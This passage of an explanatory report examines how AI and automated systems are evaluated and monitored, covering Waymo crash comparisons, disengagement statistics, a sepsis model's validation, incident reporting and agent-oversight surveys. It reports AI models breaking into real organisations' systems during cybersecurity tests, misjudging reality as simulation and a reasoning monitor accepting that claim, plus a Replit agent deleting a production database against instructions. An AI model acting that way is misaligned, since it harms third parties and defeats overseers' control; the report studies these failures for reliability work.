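This is good evidence for keeping full records. Rerunning the system helped less, but it lets a developer change a suspected step and see whether the result changes.

Better methods and newer models have also raised accuracy. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a more structured analysis that found the right step in 28% to 31% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for a plain AI judge. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on failures from the 2025 collection. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short traces, which average 9 steps, and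 in 25% to 39% of long ones, which average 29. Random guessing would be right about 11% and 3% of the time. The scores for long traces are imprecise. They differ by multiples of 3.6 percentage points, which implies that only 28 long traces were tested.

The same researchers found that the internal activity of small open models contains more information about the mistake than their answers do. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity as it read the traces. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short traces, compared with 14% for the best method of asking the model directly. The classifier needed labelled failures to learn from.

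These scores depend on what counts as the faulty step. Chen and colleagues blame a later step if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. If the shop had a checking agent at step 5 that should have noticed the outdated policy, they would blame step 5 instead of step 3. A trace can also contain many mistakes. *CatchBench* (2026) mentions a collection of 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors, almost six per trace on average.

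Naagarajan and Streif show that such choices can badly distort a score. In the collections they examined, always picking the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most failures in their own collection were omissions, in which the agent gave up, and the convention was to label the point where it gave up. They reran the failed tasks to look for a step after which success became impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, picking the last step did little better than chance.

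They therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that ignores the content. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on failures where the agent gave up, although several published systems still clearly outperformed it on other kinds of failure. A developer at the shop could use such a system to decide which part of a long trace to read first, then correct the suspected step and rerun the case to see if the failure disappears. If the agent gave up halfway, there may be no wrong step to correct, and the developer would have to look for what is missing, such as an instruction that covers the customer's problem.

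## Records from deployed systems

Traces and alarms concern individual cases. Over months, the same records can also show how often a released system fails, provided someone counts its total use as well as its failures. Suppose the shop finds 40 forbidden refunds in one four-week period and 50 in the next. If the agent handled 40,000 requests in the first period and 60,000 in the second, its failure rate fell from 1 per 1,000 to about 0.83 per 1,000, even though the number of failures rose. The number of requests is the *exposure*, the amount of use in which a failure could have happened.

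A rate also needs a fair comparison. Clerks might make 1.5 such mistakes per 1,000 requests, but if they handle all the complicated cases, the agent could still be worse at the same work. The comparison would also be unfair if the shop audited every refund the agent paid but only a tenth of those the clerks paid. The system also has to stay stable enough during the count for the rate to describe it. If a developer replaced the model halfway through the second period, the 50 failures came from two agents, and the average may not describe either.

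### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Driving has some of the best field records of any use of AI, because crashes are hard to miss and cars record their mileage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash and mileage figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

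The table gives the counts behind this figure and several related ones. The last column is a rough calculation from those counts, assuming crashes are independent and the human rate is known exactly.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
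| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large, so the result depends mainly on the expected numbers in the second column. Waymo's researchers calculated these from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the areas where the cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that the taxis used, which excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a benchmark based on the wrong mix of cities could be wrong by a factor of three.

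Crash rates for driverless and human-driven vehicles must also use the same unit. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Operators of driverless fleets count each of their own vehicles that crashes. If an analyst compared the resulting rate with the human rate of 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear to crash over 70% more often.

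Waymo and human drivers also report crashes differently. Waymo must report even slight contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In about 41% of its reported collisions involving only vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. By contrast, NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for this. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and the true figure may vary between cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

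Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo's own researchers wrote several of its methods papers, but the company releases its crash lists and mileage so that others can repeat the calculations.

### An outside comparison

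Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, compared driverless crashes from the federal reports with human crashes from state police databases (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). To account for the difference in reporting, they removed minor incidents from the driverless data. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A deployed airbag counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 22% met this standard.

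Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports this as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, chance alone means the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

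The two analyses disagree more about individual cities. Waymo's injury data shows the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90%, but IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes there, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Both figures for San Francisco could be right, because the analyses count different kinds of crash, cover different years and build their benchmarks differently. Anyone who quotes a figure for one city should therefore also give the type of crash. IIHS's check is only partly independent, because both analyses use Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

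### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis often drive empty, which makes their crashes less likely to injure someone. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect in 167 driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Among the 80 crashes in which the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

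Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. A rough calculation also suggests that empty cars explain only part of the reduction. If every Waymo crash had been as likely to hurt someone as the crashes with passengers that Jang studied, injury crashes would be about 72% below the human rate. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would shrink the gap to about 59%. Adjusting for empty cars makes sense when comparing driving skill, but not when estimating how many people robotaxis injure.

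The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and cars without recent safety features. That suits an estimate of how robotaxis change today's roads, but it is a lenient standard for a professional driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) instead compared early fleets in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers, when Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there. Waymo considers the public data on such drivers too limited for a similar comparison across many kinds of crash. It does cite an insurance study of 25 million miles, in which comparing its cars only with newer vehicles made little difference. They had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

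None of these figures covers freeways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo plans to report freeway crashes separately once it has driven enough miles there for a comparison.

The record also combines every version of Waymo's software and hardware. Dividing it by version would leave too few crashes in each group to detect differences. Recent versions contribute the most data because the fleet has grown, but the 82% figure is an average over systems that Waymo has since changed. This average supports confidence in the process that produced those versions. Waymo uses separate tests to decide whether the next version is ready.

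### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small to detect a difference. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, though this comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Even if no one had died in a Waymo crash, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human rate. With one death, the limit would rise to about 1.7.

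The drop in serious injuries is indirect evidence of fewer deaths. If deaths mostly come from the same kinds of crash as serious injuries, a 95% reduction in serious injuries makes a large reduction in deaths likely. Waymo's count of three crashes would include any fatal ones, although the company leaves out cases when it cannot obtain the police report in time. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

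Both arguments assume that driverless cars would kill people in the same ways human drivers do. The software doesn't drink or fall asleep, but it might make a rare mistake that no person would, and a simulator loaded with human crashes would not contain it. The evidence gives reason to expect fewer deaths on similar streets, but it does not yet measure how many fewer.

### Companies that publish no mileage

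Other companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but without mileage it could not calculate a crash rate for either company. Ten crashes over 100,000 miles would be a far worse record than ten over 50 million, so the counts alone do not show how safe the vehicles were.

Jang works around the missing mileage by comparing the share of crashes of each type. Among driverless crashes, the share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was also lower, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. These shares don't show how often crashes happen per mile. A fleet could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes because it has few of them or because it has many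 crashes with other vehicles.

For rear-end crashes, Jang uses a substitute for mileage. Any car in traffic can be hit from behind, so the number of times a group of cars is hit this way gives a rough measure of how much they drive. Among human drivers, the ratio of striking cars to struck cars is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12. This fits Waymo's own figures, in which rear-end injuries fell least, since a careful car can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over being hit from behind. The ratio would be misleading if driverless cars brake so sharply that other drivers hit them more often, but Jang found no sign of this.

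The federal records are easy to misread. Waymo marks a driverless trip by entering "None" as the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting "None" for 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Towing is also a poor measure of damage, because companies collect any car that can't resume driving itself. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was.

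Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written reports, and its classifications tended to follow the companies' accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore calculated the rear-end ratio from the recorded contact points instead of the model's classifications.

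### A trend that disappeared

Before companies had enough driverless miles to compare crashes, analysts often looked at *disengagements*, in which a test car leaves its autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly slope | Adjusted standard error |
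|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but Zoox had seven times as many per mile. To find out whether the companies were improving, Pan and colleagues fitted this model:

N ~ Poisson(x · exp(α + βt))

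N is the number of disengagements a company had in month t, and x is the number of miles it drove that month. The constant α sets the company's starting rate, and the slope β describes how the rate changes. Because x multiplies the rate, a company that doubles its mileage should have twice as many disengagements even if its cars are no worse. Waymo's slope of −0.021 means that its rate fell by about 2% a month (e^(−0.021) ≈ 0.979), or about 40% over two years.

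The *standard error* measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance. The Poisson model assumes that disengagements happen independently, so the variance of a monthly count equals its average. On that assumption, the standard error of Waymo's slope was 0.011. The slope was 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold of about two, so it looked like weak evidence of improvement.

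Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied more than expected under a Poisson model. To measure the excess, Pan and colleagues squared the difference between each observed and expected count, divided it by the expected count, added up the results and divided the total by the degrees of freedom (the number of months minus the number of fitted constants). A Poisson process gives a value near 1, but Waymo's was 2.03. Disengagements may have come in clusters, perhaps because the cars moved to new routes or the fleet changed.

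The standard error therefore has to be multiplied by the square root of 2.03, which raises it from 0.011 to 0.016. The slope is then 1.3 standard errors below zero. The data are consistent with anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise, so Waymo's apparent improvement can no longer be distinguished from no change. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the same adjustment.

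Clustering can erase a small trend, but it matters much less for Waymo's crash comparison, where the difference is fivefold. If injury crashes varied as much as Waymo's disengagements did, the interval around the 82% reduction would widen only from 79–85% to about 78–86%.

Disengagement counts are also a poor substitute for crash counts. A cautious test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car, and a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupts does not appear in the count. Pan and colleagues warn against combining disengagements with collisions without also modelling the severity of each event.

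### Checking a medical prediction in another hospital

Hospitals keep detailed records of every patient, so researchers can run a model on past cases and compare its predictions with what happened. An *external validation* does this with patients whose data the developer did not use.

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that repeatedly scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although few outsiders had tested it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the AUROC was only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. That is not far above the 0.5 expected from random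 ranking.

At the alert threshold that the hospital used, the results per 1,000 stays were roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The study covers one hospital system and an early version of the model, so it is weak evidence about sepsis prediction today, but it is good evidence that a developer's accuracy figure may not hold in another hospital. The researchers could find this because they had all four numbers in the table. A file of missed cases would have shown some failures, but not how often the model was right.

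### Why medicine has fewer denominators

Complete counts like Michigan's are rarely available nationwide for medical AI. The FDA collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, but the reports do not include how many times doctors used each device, and the agency warns against using them to calculate rates. Hospitals could often work out the number of uses from their own records, but those records are in separate private systems. A manufacturer's change control plan can specify in advance how to test an update, but it does not measure how often the device errs in daily use.

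Failures of medical AI systems are also harder to detect. A tumour that software missed may not come to light for a year, whereas a crash is obvious within seconds. Treatment can hide whether an alert was correct. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record may show a false alarm, making the system look worse even though it helped prevent the illness.

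The contrast with driving is partly due to what companies happen to disclose. Every driverless car company can measure the miles its cars drive, but the public has a usable crash rate mainly because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers the current federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

### What agents would need to record

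General-purpose agents have no equivalent of a car's mileage or a patient's medical record. Pan and colleagues found no public collection of field records that links agents' failures to how much people used them. Engineers can use incident reports to recognise types of failure, but not to estimate a failure rate. Pan and colleagues recommend defining each type of failure in advance and recording failures alongside the amount of use, measured in task-hours or tool calls, and the versions of the model, documents, memory and rules in use.

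The unit of exposure can change the conclusion. Suppose the shop's old agent makes five tool calls per request and fails on one request in 1,000, while a new one makes 20 calls per request and fails on two in 1,000. Failures per tool call have halved, but failures per customer request have doubled. The shop should count failures per request because its limit concerns customers, though a developer looking for a faulty tool might prefer to count them per call.

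The outside researchers best placed to assess a system often lack the necessary data. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, observe that a company's own staff usually have full access to a system, while outside researchers can often only send it inputs and study the outputs. An outsider can discover this way that an agent sometimes pays forbidden refunds, but not how many refunds it handled last month. The company would have to publish that number or give an auditor access to its logs.

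Records from a deployed system can settle a dispute only if both sides agree on the measure. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it produced different rates of false alarms for different racial groups. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both sides could cite the same records because they defined fairness differently.

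Unlike Waymo, the shop can assign incoming requests at random to the agent or a clerk, so that both receive the same mix of easy and difficult cases, and have another clerk check the results without knowing who made each decision. It would still need to keep the agent unchanged for long enough to estimate its rate of forbidden refunds. If the shop released a new version every week, each would handle only 10,000 requests. Ten forbidden refunds among them would be consistent with a true rate of 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000, so the shop couldn't tell whether the version was well under its limit or well over it.

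## Incidents that earlier checks had missed

An incident report describes one failure in detail but usually doesn't record how often the system worked, so it can't provide a failure rate. However, a single failure can disprove an assumption that thousands of successful tests seemed to support. If the refund agent issues a late refund on day 45, the shop knows that late refunds are possible, and a developer may discover from the trace that the agent's documents include last year's policy.

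### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo described the first cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the federal regulator, NHTSA. In April 2026, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well its cars detected closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

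Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated its software in the second half of June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down near them. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

The failures returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on 6 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars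 can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

The assumption that the June update had solved the problem was false. Waymo's crash record could not have shown this, because it excludes freeways and the company reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. A fleet can crash much less often than human drivers and still have a fault that a regulator considers an "imminent hazard".

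### A test environment that was not sealed

Anthropic tests whether its models can break into computer systems, using exercises that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that an outside partner's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and that models in the exercises had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The four incidents involved seven test runs.

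The models' judgment also failed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. An internal research model made the same mistake at first but stopped when it realised the target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the exercise, it usually continued.

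Several layers of protection could have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner:

| Layer | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Test environment | A configuration mistake left internet access open |
| Checks before the tests | Nobody confirmed that every route to the internet was closed |
| Instructions to the models | The prompts stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look |
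| The models' judgment | The models misread signs that their targets were real or off limits |
| Live monitoring | No monitor stopped the runs |
| Later review | Nobody noticed the incidents until July, and the first search missed one |
| Affected organisations | The first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed |

These layers did not fail independently. The belief that the environment was sealed made close supervision seem less necessary, and the models got the same belief from their prompts. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor would not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

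Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. Anthropic has since added such tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution and use monitors that can end a run. Prompts should tell a model not to use the internet rather than assert that it has no access.

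Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. By September, it had found biased reasoning and recklessness, and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. An early incident report can therefore describe the events correctly but misidentify their cause. The two explanations call for different repairs, since closing the internet connection would prevent the same incident but would not improve the models' judgment.

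### Instructions and promises

In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues list this among several failures by agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments. The case shows that an instruction is not enough to prevent an action, because an agent may obey it in every test and still be able to disobey it later.

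Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted account's. For example, giving the shop's agent an account that can't delete order records would be safer than telling it never to delete them.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a tribunal held the airline responsible. The chatbot took no forbidden action. An airline that checked only its bookings and payments would have missed this failure, because the mistake was in the advice.

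The refund agent could fail in the same way. If it promises a refund on day 45, the payment program will block the payment, and the shop's count of forbidden refunds will stay at zero. But the customer will have a written promise, which the shop may have to honour. The shop's quality gate therefore also counts false statements to customers as failures.

### Why incident reports do not give a rate

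The number of public incident reports depends on four quantities:

reports = N · p · d · r

Here N is the number of times people used the system, p is the probability of failure on each use, d is the share of failures that someone notices, and r is the share of noticed failures that become public. Usually only the number of reports is known. If one failure in ten becomes public, ten reports could come from 10,000 uses of a system that fails once in 100, or from ten million uses of a system that fails once in 100,000.

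Reports of incidents may also rise only because people have started looking for them. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. Counted by date of disclosure, Anthropic's incidents would appear to rise suddenly that summer, although the earliest had happened in January. Because incidents can go unnoticed until someone looks, an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

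An incident rate can be hard to interpret even when the total number of runs is known. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found six involved in incidents, or about one in 23,500. Yet when the company simulated the situation that Mythos 5 had faced, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both figures can be right because the first includes several models and presumably many runs in which a model had no reason to look outside the exercise, while the second covers one model in a situation designed to provoke the failure.

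Neither figure estimates how often the failure would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic considers that unlikely, because users don't normally instruct the model to carry out a cyberattack and released models have additional safeguards. This argument is reasonable, but the incidents can't confirm it. Two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated runs, which suggests improvement but doesn't show how they would behave on a real network.

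### Turning reports into repairs

Many engineering organisations handle failures through a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*, or FRACAS. For the refund on day 45, the shop might use these steps:

1. *Report*: A clerk records the refund, the full trace, the versions in use and the number of requests the agent has handled.
2. *Analysis*: A developer finds last year's policy among the agent's documents. The developer also discovers why the quality gate missed it: none of the test requests fell between day 31 and day 60.
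3. *Correction*: The developer removes the old policy and adds requests from that period to the gate.
4. *Verification*: The shop checks that late refunds have stopped, and closes the case only if they have.

Pan and colleagues treat every change to a model, policy or permission as a repair, and recommend comparing the failure rate before and after it. The comparison is useful even when the first diagnosis is wrong, because a repair that addresses the wrong cause won't reduce the failure rate.

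Waymo's school bus incidents show that a software repair can seem to work while problems remain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software released from 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this case through its own field monitoring. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated the software by 17 November and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates.

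A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

Repairs for rare failures take a long time to verify. The 13 freeway incidents from April and May that Waymo detailed happened on only three days, probably because cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same closure. If such days come once every two weeks on average, a repair that changes nothing still has a 37% chance of being followed by two weeks without an incident. It would take about six weeks without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all.

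A developer can get evidence sooner by recreating the conditions, for example by having cars approach many closures with a specialist behind the wheel. The closures need to vary, because a test that closely copies the original incident may show only that the software can now handle that one. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own new tests, which cover the incidents it found but probably leave other gaps.

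### Who keeps the loop closed

American law gives outsiders a part in this process for cars. Manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. Waymo reported on 1 May 2026 that its cars might drive onto flooded roads, and NHTSA acknowledged the recall ten days later in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). NHTSA can still investigate a repair after the manufacturer says it has fixed the fault, as it is doing in the school bus case. California can also keep the cars off its freeways until it is satisfied.

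The process for AI agents depends more on the companies themselves. Anthropic found its incidents through a voluntary search. It has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks, with wide access to its records and staff. That is much better than an internal review alone, but another company could decline to do the same.

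The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models both include duties to report serious incidents to the authorities. These reports could reveal dangerous failures that a company would prefer to keep private. A late refund would be far too minor to report, so the laws would do little to help shops learn from each other's ordinary mistakes.

Public databases of AI incidents can include smaller failures, but they rely heavily on news reports and voluntary disclosures. An entry on the shop's late refund would be most useful if it recorded how many requests the agent had handled and whether the fix worked, so that another shop could decide whether to copy the fix.

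## Surveys and experiments on what people rely on

Evidence about a system helps only if people act on it. A manager at the shop might release the agent without reading its test results, and a clerk might approve whatever it recommends. Surveys and interviews give some idea of which checks organisations carry out. Controlled experiments can test whether people rely on an AI system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

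### How teams check their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how they keep the agents reliable. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned agents in production or a pilot. They began the interviews with teams they already knew, and found survey respondents through a Berkeley conference, a meetup, an online course and social media.

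Their abstract reports that 74% of the agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the survey shows only that 23 of the 31 people who answered the question used human review. Respondents could choose several methods, so their answers don't show that it was their main check. On the same question, 52% reported using AI judges and 42% fixed rules. Even for a random sample of 31, the 95% interval around 74% would run from about 57% to 86%.

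In the interviews, every team that used an AI judge also had people check some results, usually those in which the judge had little confidence and a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, comparisons between live versions, and monitoring. Some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data before they could test anything. Teams also may not learn the right answer until later. An insurance agent's mistake, for example, may come to light only through a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

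Most teams therefore limited what an agent could do. Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68% had agents that took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% had agents that took fewer than five. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change it.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues caution that these figures are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The sample over-represents people in the researchers' networks, and the main results leave out projects that never reached a pilot. Those projects may also have used human review and short workflows, so the survey can't show that these practices made the others succeed. Later surveys used different questions and respondents, so they can't show how the figures have changed since 2025.

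### How far people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records rather than survey answers, which depend on what people remember and choose to report. The records come from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches in which it works without stopping, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

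New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the records don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions.

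A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by the customers' agents. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, so people were less involved where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see every safeguard its customers used.

### Agents that pass their tests and fail customers

Teams record what their agents do more often than they check whether the agents did it correctly. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, 89% had some way of observing their agents, but only 52% ran them on test sets and 37% evaluated them in live use. LangChain sells tools for observing and evaluating agents, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 young companies from one startup accelerator. Three had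 structured test sets with automated evaluation, seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and 17 reported low confidence in their product or in how they evaluated it.

*The agent evaluation gap* (2026), a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, covered 157 organisations with at least 100 employees in June 2026. Half reported that in the past year they had released an agent or other AI feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer. In live use, 51% monitored only whether the agent was functioning, using measures such as speed, cost and errors, while 23% automatically checked whether its answers were right. The first kind of monitoring would miss a refund that the agent paid promptly but was not allowed to give.

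Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a later survey of 140 people in August. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen an agent or feature pass the tests and then fail a customer. This is weaker evidence against the tests than it seems, because one failure is enough for a yes. If the refund agent just met the shop's limit of one failure per 1,000 requests, it would still pay about ten forbidden refunds a week, and the shop would answer yes. A company with millions of customers is more likely to answer yes than a small one with a much worse agent.

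Trust also seems to have fallen sharply between the July and August surveys, but the two may have reached different kinds of company. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. Over the same month, reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, and adoption is unlikely to have nearly doubled that quickly. Plumb acknowledges that both groups were self-selected, although the fall in trust also appeared among final purchasing decision-makers.

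*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company. In the survey, 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after release, rising to 81% among those with the most mature governance. Those enterprises may be more likely to withdraw an agent because their governance reveals more problems, or because they run more agents. Even with its much larger sample, the survey can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show that governance makes agents worse.

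Surveys also provide little evidence about whether a check changes anyone's decisions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, found much more evidence about how well monitors detect problems than about how they affect the people who use them.

### More reliance is not always better reliance

Experiments on reliance usually give people a task, show them an AI system's advice and record whether they follow it. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and *underreliance*, the share of its right answers that they reject.

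Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 of the refund agent's recommendations to approve or decline, of which 900 are right. The table compares the clerk's original behaviour with two possible changes:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original behaviour | 720 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 740 |
| The clerk trusts all advice more | 855 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 860 |
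| The clerk gets better at spotting mistakes | 810 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 860 |

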